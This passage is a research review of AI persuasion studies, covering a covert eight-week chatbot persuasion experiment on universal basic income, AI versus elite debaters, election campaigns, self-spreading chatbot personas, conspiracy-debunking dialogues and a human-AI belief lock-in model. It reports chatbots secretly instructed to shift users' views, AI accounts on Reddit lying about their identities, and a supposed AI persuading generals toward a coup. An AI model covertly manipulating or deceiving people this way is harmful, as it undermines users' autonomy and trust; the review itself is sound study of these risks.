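| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The coaching, which 43 of them received, consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly.

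The AI lost its lead over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The estimated difference between them was then zero, give or take 1.7 points. Without the limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. The limits also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Because the researchers limited length and speed together, the result doesn't show which mattered more. Either way, the advantage depends on people reading several long messages on a subject someone else has chosen.

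In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. In the Forethought article *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not predict how people make larger donations. The participants were also giving away money they had only just received.

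### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company trying to influence its users would presumably be more discreet. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of discreet persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

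Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and paid people in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For one group, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against each user's opinion of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. The chatbot was told to keep the argument to a sentence or two, make it at most once per conversation, and do so only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without this instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

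| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is hard to distinguish from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.069 standard deviations, and the interval for the monthly payment runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. Seven weekly surveys found no detectable effect and no sign that one was building.

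One reason is that many users never heard the argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned UBI to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. Even so, UBI came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. The researchers had used an AI method to refine the chatbot's instruction until the chatbot raised UBI often and naturally. When they tested the final instruction on 100 opening messages from earlier conversations, the chatbot raised UBI in 30% of cases when arguing for it and 23% when arguing against it.

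Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap, however. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on people who heard the argument because of the experiment:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

If everyone had heard the argument, the effect might have doubled, but it would still have been about a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. Users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings to bring up UBI heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few openings, but their views did not shift any more.

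The covert argument was also shorter. The sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat, and they appeared in answers to people who had asked about something else. Timing matters too, because the researchers measured the overt effect immediately and the covert effect up to eight weeks after a user heard the argument. Among users whose conversations offered an opening to bring up UBI within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 standard deviations. This comparison is less reliable because users determined when they had such conversations.

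A smaller experiment on the same platform suggests that a hidden instruction to a chatbot can persuade people much more when they discuss the subject it covers. Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly told to present it favourably. The users' opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as far as in the main experiment.

More forceful persuasion might drive users away. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it. Velez and colleagues also generated overtly persuasive replies to messages that had received covert ones. A reward model trained to predict people's preferences scored the overt replies 0.41 standard deviations lower than the covert ones. A company that tuned its chatbot to please users would therefore tend to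 remove heavy-handed political argument, but not falsehoods that users enjoy hearing.

Many Americans have no firm opinion on UBI, which should have made persuasion easier in the experiment. But the researchers did not train the models to persuade, and they warned participants that they might encounter persuasive material. A determined company could have a larger effect, though it would also be easier to catch.

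The researchers measured whether the chatbot changed its users' minds, but did not track what those users told other people. If each person the chatbot persuades then persuades more than one other, the belief keeps spreading even after the company removes the instruction. A small direct effect can therefore lead to wide spread, but only if people like to repeat the idea. The researchers chose UBI because it came up easily in conversation, so it may not be such an idea.

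### How many people will talk politics with a chatbot?

*AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, summarises a *Science* feature on AI persuasion. It reports that Yale researchers advertised on Facebook, offering to pay people to discuss politics with an AI. The advertisement reached 8,000 people, and 73 of them (0.9%) stayed for at least two turns of conversation.

The figure probably comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). Joshua Kalla, a Yale professor, also worked on the field experiment. The paper considers the cost of getting voters to listen, and divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Using simulations based on real campaign costs, Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Voters' low interest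 makes AI persuasion more expensive, but it can still compete with traditional campaigning.

A company that already has an audience doesn't need to persuade each person very well, because reach can matter more than persuasiveness. As a rough calculation, suppose a campaign invited 100,000 people to an openly persuasive conversation about UBI. If 0.9% accepted and the conversation raised support among them by 21 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 190 supporters. If the same 100,000 people already used a chatbot that covertly raised support by one point, it would gain about 1,000. The one-point effect could easily be zero, however, and the two estimates come from different groups of people.

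The field experiment also attracted few participants. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, enrolled. Many of the others probably never opened the email, so we can't tell from these figures how many people refused. People also don't often raise politics with chatbots they already use. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Politics, public policy and social issues together came up in nearly 6%.

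### The dispute over missing persuasion

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli looks for signs that campaigns and governments are using AI to win elections and finds almost none. They should already be doing so if AI systems can out-argue champion debaters.

Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost heavily. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about persuasive chatbots because it concerns advertisements. A four-point polling error could also easily hide a one-point swing, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements.

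The evidence on text messages is more relevant. Tadepalli reports that 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, targeting 100,000 voters would produce 170 to 340 long exchanges. Replying doesn't mean being persuaded, and according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns use such texts to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them. But the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were far shorter than an hour, so some of the voters who left sooner may still have read enough to change their minds.

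Foreign propagandists have done no better. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation reaches real audiences. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Such reports may miss the most successful operations, since they include only those that were detected. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

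Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Unlike the people a canvasser meets at the door, volunteers have agreed to a long conversation, probably don't feel strongly about the subject, and tend to trust the AI from the start.

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes a similar argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He considers persuasion the easy part, getting someone's attention harder, and changing an opinion that person has already formed harder still. The field experiment supports him on attention. The evidence on settled opinions is less clear. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. But the debaters had picked policies they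 expected to argue for successfully, and people may be more stubborn about abortion or their choice of party.

Linch agrees that AI has had little persuasive effect on the world so far. Weighing the experiments against the lack of visible results, Linch places current systems between an average person and an average professional persuader in overall persuasive ability, which extends well beyond debating to building relationships, deceiving people and starting movements. Linch also notes that people in persuasion-heavy jobs have not taken up AI as eagerly as programmers have, which would be surprising if AI already did most of their work better than they do.

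In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) writes that AI is reasonably likely to surpass the best human persuaders in the near future. Linch has in mind a persuader substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, not anything like hypnosis.

One reason to take this possibility seriously is that experiments may not show everything AI systems can do. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments by its model GPT-4o in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users ask others to challenge their opinions. The model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich then secretly used the same model to run accounts on the real forum, and their rate of changing people's minds was at about the 98th percentile of users. The two percentiles measure different things, and the Zurich accounts also lied about who they were, with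 one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the study unethical but thinks the lying made it realistic, since anyone using AI to manipulate people would probably lie too.

The Zurich accounts persuaded people outside a laboratory, so AI persuasion can work in real life. But people on r/ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments and are prepared to read long ones. The case fits Tadepalli's explanation, because the accounts didn't have to search for willing listeners.

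Some of the methods Linch worries about need only a few listeners. An AI system might persuade each of several generals that the others already support a coup, which could make the claim true. An AI companion already has its user's attention every evening. The average voter's lack of interest in politics provides little protection against either. Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist whose views Huxiu reports, is more doubtful. Because people have studied persuasion for thousands of years, he suspects that we are already closer to the limit of persuasion than to the starting point. Linch also now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can fully automate AI research.

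### Personas that recruit their own carriers

So far, somebody has always decided what the AI should promote. An idea could also spread through chatbots without a campaign if it led users to pass it on.

Adele Lopez described a possible case in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Some people's chatbots had taken on personas, or consistent characters, that talked about spirals and recursion. Users defended the personas and posted their writing online, and some shared prompts meant to produce the same persona in other people's chats. Sharing these prompts helps the persona spread, much as following the instructions in the Facebook message about five Fridays helped that message spread.

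Public posts are good evidence that such personas existed, but they don't reliably show how many people were involved. Estimates based on them leave out users who kept their conversations private and may count one person with several accounts more than once. The posts also don't show how many readers tried the prompts and lost interest.

The essay *Persona Parasitology* treats the personas as parasites, and readers debated whether selection or deliberate design had shaped them. Users may have tried many prompts and copied the ones that worked without anyone understanding why, or a person or chatbot may have deliberately written a prompt that would spread. Both can happen together, as when a designer writes ten prompts and other users copy only one.

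A simpler explanation is that a chatbot's training may lead it to produce the same persona in thousands of separate conversations. The persona would then be an attractor of the model and could become common without anybody copying it. It should largely disappear when the developer retires the model, whereas a persona that spreads through prompts might reappear in other companies' chatbots.

### What the Digico simulation assumes

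In the Digico simulation, AI systems that send messages faster than people get 80–95% of all views, and propaganda converts about half of the simulated humans. Both figures are much larger than anything in the field experiment.

Speed alone could produce the first figure. If every message had the same chance of being seen, AI systems would get 80% of views by sending four messages for each human one, and 95% by sending nineteen. But on a real platform, a ranking algorithm determines which messages people see, and users can block accounts or leave. The operations in OpenAI's report sent many messages that hardly anyone read.

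The second figure depends on how simulated people respond to propaganda and whether they can change their minds back. Suppose each message converts 1% of the people who don't yet believe it, and nobody ever stops believing. After n messages, the share converted is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The share of believers reaches half after 69 messages and 90% after 230, so the result depends on when the simulation stops. If 1% of believers also gave up the belief with each message, the share would level off at half, as in the earlier model with equal rates of joining and leaving. If 5% gave it up, the share would level off at one in six.

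Experiments with real people give very different values for these rates. A modeller who used the 21-point shift from a single overt conversation would predict rapid mass conversion, while one who used the one-point shift from eight weeks of covert persuasion would predict almost none. Simulated people also have nothing to distract them from a message unless the modeller gives them some reason to ignore it.

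### What would show selection at work

To show that selection is shaping ideas spread by AI, researchers would need to find three things in the field: variants of an idea, differences in how well those variants spread, and inheritance, meaning that copies resemble their source more than they resemble other variants. The field experiment wasn't designed to test this. Its chatbot used two mirror-image instructions that stayed the same for eight weeks, and nobody tracked what users repeated.

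Prompts that users share to produce a persona would be a good place to look, because they are written down. Suppose researchers find 100 versions of such a prompt, and half of them ask the reader to pass it on. Each version with the request leaves three copies and each version without it leaves one, so 150 of the 200 copies, or 75%, come from versions with the request. Let S be the difference between this share and the original 50%, or 25 percentage points. It is the selection term of the Price equation. Let h be the fraction of the difference between versions that copying preserves. Then, if copying doesn't otherwise favour either version:

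change in the share with the request = h × S

If users copy the prompts exactly, h is 1 and the share with the request rises to 75%. Suppose users instead ask a chatbot to rewrite the prompts, and the request appears in 70% of the copies made from versions with it and 30% of the copies made from versions without it. Then h is 0.4 and the share rises only to 60%. If every copy has a 50% chance of including the request, whatever it was copied from, h is 0 and the share stays at 50%, even though some versions still leave three times as many copies as others.

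Researchers would also have to establish who copied whom. Scholars of medieval manuscripts do this by looking for shared mistakes, and odd phrases or misspellings could serve the same purpose here. Researchers could start thousands of fresh conversations with the same model, without the prompt, to measure how often the persona appears without copying. They could also randomly assign versions of a prompt to different online groups, so that a popular group didn't make a weak version look successful. They would need to count repeated reposting by the same accounts separately from new users, or a few hundred fake accounts would look like widespread adoption.

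To show whether selection favours truth, researchers would also have to check the claims in each version. Readers may do little of this checking themselves. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

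## How long do induced and defended beliefs last?

A belief can become permanent only if hardly anyone gives it up. In the earlier model with turnover, losing 2% of its holders each year cut a belief's long-run share from 60% to 20%. Conspiracy theories are a good place to look for how often people actually give up defended beliefs, because they come with ready explanations of why outsiders deny them.

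These beliefs change little when left alone. Williams, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories*, surveyed 498 Australians and New Zealanders at monthly intervals, up to seven times each. Stable differences between people accounted for about 91% of the variation in their overall scores. But most participants were sceptics, so much of this stability was continued disbelief, and the scores of stronger believers varied more. In Austria, Stieger, Gumhalter and colleagues (2013), in *Girl in the cellar*, found that belief in conspiracy theories about a famous kidnapping fell only slightly between 2009 and 2011. They questioned different people each time, so they couldn't tell how many individuals changed their minds.

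### Talking believers out of it

Conspiracy beliefs can weaken substantially within minutes when someone argues against them well. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), believers described a conspiracy theory and their reasons for accepting it, then discussed it for about eight minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average. In the first of two experiments, it fell by 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than among people who had chatted about something else.

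When the researchers asked the same people again two months later, the estimated change since the conversation was 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 2.3). Few persuasive effects last this well. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, found that only 36% to 42% of their chatbots' effect remained after a month. But two months is a short time, and the interval allows for a rebound of 2.3 points. At that rate, half the effect would be gone in about nine months.

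In June 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released a corrected dataset in September, which cuts the main sample from 2,190 people to 2,044. The average reduction in belief is still about 20% and is still present after two months, though the more detailed figures above come from the original version. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

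Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) also repeated their original result in *Just the Facts*, which reports two new experiments with 2,193 Americans that changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect clearly weakened only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, and belief then fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. Warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, although the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about six points. A cult leader's warning about outsiders may therefore need to include a reason to distrust them, since expecting an argument seems to offer little protection on its own.

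In the second experiment, 23.1% of the believers who talked to the AI about their theory crossed from the "true" side of the scale to the "false" side, compared with 1.5% of the control group. The larger figure can serve as the yearly leaving rate, b, in the earlier formula x = a / (a + b). Suppose the joining rate, a, is 0.01 and every believer has one such conversation a year:

x = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.231) = 4%

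If only one believer in fifty has the conversation, b falls to 0.0046 and the belief's long-run share is 68%. Both results may overstate the AI's effect, because the researchers measured belief only minutes after the conversation and some people may return to the belief later. But they suggest that such beliefs survive partly because their holders rarely talk with a well-informed opponent.

### Believers who don't move

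The drop in belief varied widely between groups. In the 2024 study, belief fell by only 5.8 points among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world. In the 2026 replication, it fell by 7.3 points among those whose friends and relatives mostly shared the belief, compared with about 13 points overall, though this difference could be due to chance.

Studies disagree about whether AI conversations can change the minds of the most committed believers. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested such conversations on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud, and the strongest deniers of the result changed the most. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* tested a chatbot that asked believers about their reasons and doubts. The people most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere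 did not change their beliefs, even though the experiment excluded anyone who was completely certain. The two results may be compatible, because the second chatbot offered no counterevidence, which *Just the Facts* found to be essential.

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) report in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that, in conversations from the 2024 study, the most invested participants often resisted by dismissing the AI as naive. One told the AI that it believed anything written down, and another said it saw only sunshine while the world was much darker. Nguyen describes the same defence in echo chambers. A belief may also serve a purpose for its holder that facts can't. Oktar, a researcher interviewed by Nautilus, expects information alone to have little effect on such beliefs.

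New conspiracy theories are harder to refute because there is less evidence to use against them. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested AI conversations within days of the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by about 7 points relative to the control group. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had argued with the AI had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second attempt would be hidden. A month after the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no such effect on beliefs about a church shooting, although general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower.

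Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part in a study. Someone who thinks universities belong to the conspiracy is unlikely to sign up, so the true share of believers who won't change their minds is probably higher than the experiments suggest. Beliefs that an AI has only just induced seem less secure, since Costello and colleagues used a second conversation to reverse the ones induced in their experiment.

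### Teaching people to resist

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could build resistance to persuasion much as they do to a virus, by meeting a weakened argument and its rebuttal before the full-strength version. Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and others have applied this method, called inoculation, to misinformation. The cult leader in Nguyen's example uses much the same method, so experiments on inoculation give some idea of how long deliberately induced resistance lasts.

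Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) followed 11,759 people across five experiments in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. In one, participants read a warning about a misleading petition that disputes the scientific consensus on climate change. In another, they played *Bad News*, a game in which players spread fake news. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

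| Time since inoculation | Text | Game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 8–9 days | 0.38 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| 29 days | 0.28 | No significant effect |

The text lost half its effect in about a week and then faded more slowly. A second reading after about a week raised the effect on day 29 to 0.48, although the gain over a single reading could be due to chance. The second reading helped people remember the message but did not increase their motivation to resist misinformation, and Maertens and colleagues conclude that these effects fade mainly because people forget. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier experiment in which a game's benefit disappeared within two months, but lasted three months when researchers kept testing the players.

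Induced resistance therefore seems to need regular renewal. Many religious groups renew it through weekly services, and an AI adviser could do so every day at almost no cost.

It also matters whether inoculation makes people better judges or merely more suspicious, because general suspicion would also work against corrections and so help to preserve errors. Suppose a woman believes 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones. If training lowers these figures to 78% and 20%, she has become more discerning. If it lowers them to 60% and 20%, the gap is unchanged and she just rejects more of everything. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with inoculation games in 2023 and concluded that the games had mainly made players more suspicious. The street epistemologist experiment suggests something similar, because reflection weakened ordinary beliefs, such as the idea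 that spicy food is good for the metabolism, about as much as it weakened belief in conspiracy theories.

### Religions and closed communities

Experiments last for months, but religion provides evidence over whole lives. In Pew Research Center's 2023–24 survey of American religion, 35% of adults had a different religious identity from the one they grew up with. Of those raised Catholic, 57% were still Catholic. In India, Israel, Nigeria and Thailand, Pew found that at least 95% of adults still belonged to their childhood religion. These surveys record what people call themselves, so they miss members who no longer believe.

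Strong defences against outsiders don't guarantee that a group will keep its children. Jehovah's Witnesses warn members about outside influences and shun many of those who leave, yet in Pew's 2014 survey only about a third of Americans raised as Witnesses still belonged. Among the Amish, about 85% of young people join the church as adults. Amish communities run their own schools, speak their own dialect and provide much of their members' work, so a person who leaves has to rebuild almost every part of their life. Large families more than make up for the losses, since at that rate a couple with six children would raise about five new members.

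*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the best-known study of a failed prophecy, has recently lost much of its authority. It described a small American group that expected a flood and rescue by flying saucers, and reported that members became keener to win converts when neither came. Using newly opened archives, Thomas Kelly argued in 2025 that the group had already been seeking converts before the prophecy failed, and that it gave up its beliefs and broke apart soon afterward. If he is right, this was an ordinary case of people leaving a belief after it failed in public, as the surviving Xhosa believers eventually did.

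### When people and a model echo each other

A false belief could also become entrenched without anyone defending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which people learn from a language model while the model learns from what people write. Each side treats the other's opinion as independent evidence, so both count the same evidence repeatedly.

The mathematical model has N members, one AI and N − 1 people. Each person repeatedly takes noisy measurements of an unknown quantity and combines them with the AI's estimate. The AI combines the estimates of all the people. The AI's trust in each person is λ₁, and each person's trust in the AI is λ₂. A trust of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full, and 0.1 means counting a tenth of it.

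Suppose the AI's estimate gains one unit of unearned confidence. Each of the N − 1 people picks up λ₂ units of it, and the AI then takes back λ₁ times what each person picked up. After one trip round the loop, the original unit has become (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. It grows with every trip if:

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 101 members and a trust of exactly 0.1 on both sides, the result is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If trust is 0.11, each unit grows to 1.21 units after one trip, 6.7 after ten and 45 after twenty. People's own measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so the compounding confidence outgrows that evidence, and the group becomes certain of an estimate that depends heavily on its earliest measurements. If trust is 0.09, each unit shrinks to 0.81 after one trip, and the group eventually finds the truth.

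Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the group has no chance of settling on the true value, but their theorem counts even a slightly wrong estimate as false. If 100 people start with independent errors, their early average will usually be close to the truth, and locking it in may do little harm. The danger is greater when everybody starts with the same mistake and better evidence arrives later, such as when doctors have all learned the wrong dose of a drug.

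Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so even with millions of users, the threshold may be harder to cross than it looks. An AI that averaged its users' opinions would give each user a weight of 1 / (N − 1). The condition would then reduce to λ₂ > 1, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

The basic model also keeps trust constant, but people may trust an adviser less once they notice that it repeats their own opinions. Suppose the 100 people in the example halve their trust in the AI from 0.11 to 0.055 after fifty trips round the loop. Each unit of confidence then shrinks to 0.605 on every trip, so the confidence accumulated over the fifty trips disappears in about nineteen. Their own measurements then pull the estimate back to the truth. Even in this model, the false belief lasts only as long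 as the excessive trust does, provided that people keep measuring for themselves. If they stop measuring because asking the AI is easier, nothing corrects the false belief.

Independent checks would also weaken the loop. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion. For instance, a model that learns from whether its code runs gets evidence its users did not supply.

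They also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano. Each agent held an opinion on a question from r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round the agents consulted an authority, which was the same model summarising the agents' own opinions. On all four questions, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents started out divided, but after 200 rounds nearly all of them were at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

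The simulation shows that the agents' beliefs converged, but not that they converged on falsehoods, since the questions have no agreed answer. The agents also received no new evidence, and the researchers told them how much to trust the authority. Because one language model played every agent, its biases may have caused some of the convergence, as they did in the retelling chains.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the diversity of ideas in users' messages, mainly on morality, politics and religion. Diversity on these subjects fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across all subjects, it fell for both groups.

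They then looked at three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at all three. Other measures gave less consistent results, and one showed an upward turn at one of the switches. Among the most active 1% of users, diversity was lower on all six measures after updates, but only two of the differences were statistically significant.

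Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might attract different tasks, and people can ask about fewer subjects without changing what they believe. The findings are consistent with a feedback loop, but they don't show that anyone adopted a false belief or became harder to correct.

### Beyond a lifetime

Many beliefs last for most of a person's life, and some communities pass theirs on to nearly all their children. Even small losses add up over generations. If a group kept 95% of each generation, won no converts and had just enough children to replace the parents, it would shrink to 60% of its original size after ten generations and to 0.6% after a hundred. Religions have lasted for thousands of years because births and conversions replaced the people who left. Their teachings have also changed. The Catholic Church, for example,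 once condemned all interest on loans.

An idea can persist after individual believers stop believing it, if other people adopt it. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports lasting reductions in participants' belief in such theories, but theories of this kind have circulated for centuries.

Nobody has followed beliefs that AI induced or defended for long enough to know whether they could last for generations. Even if researchers followed 300 believers for a year and none gave up the belief, the true rate of giving it up could still be as high as 1% a year, and at that rate half would give it up within 69 years. The argument that such beliefs could become nearly permanent depends on the technologies MacAskill describes, such as minds that don't age and can edit their own beliefs, and there is no data on how often such minds would give up a belief.
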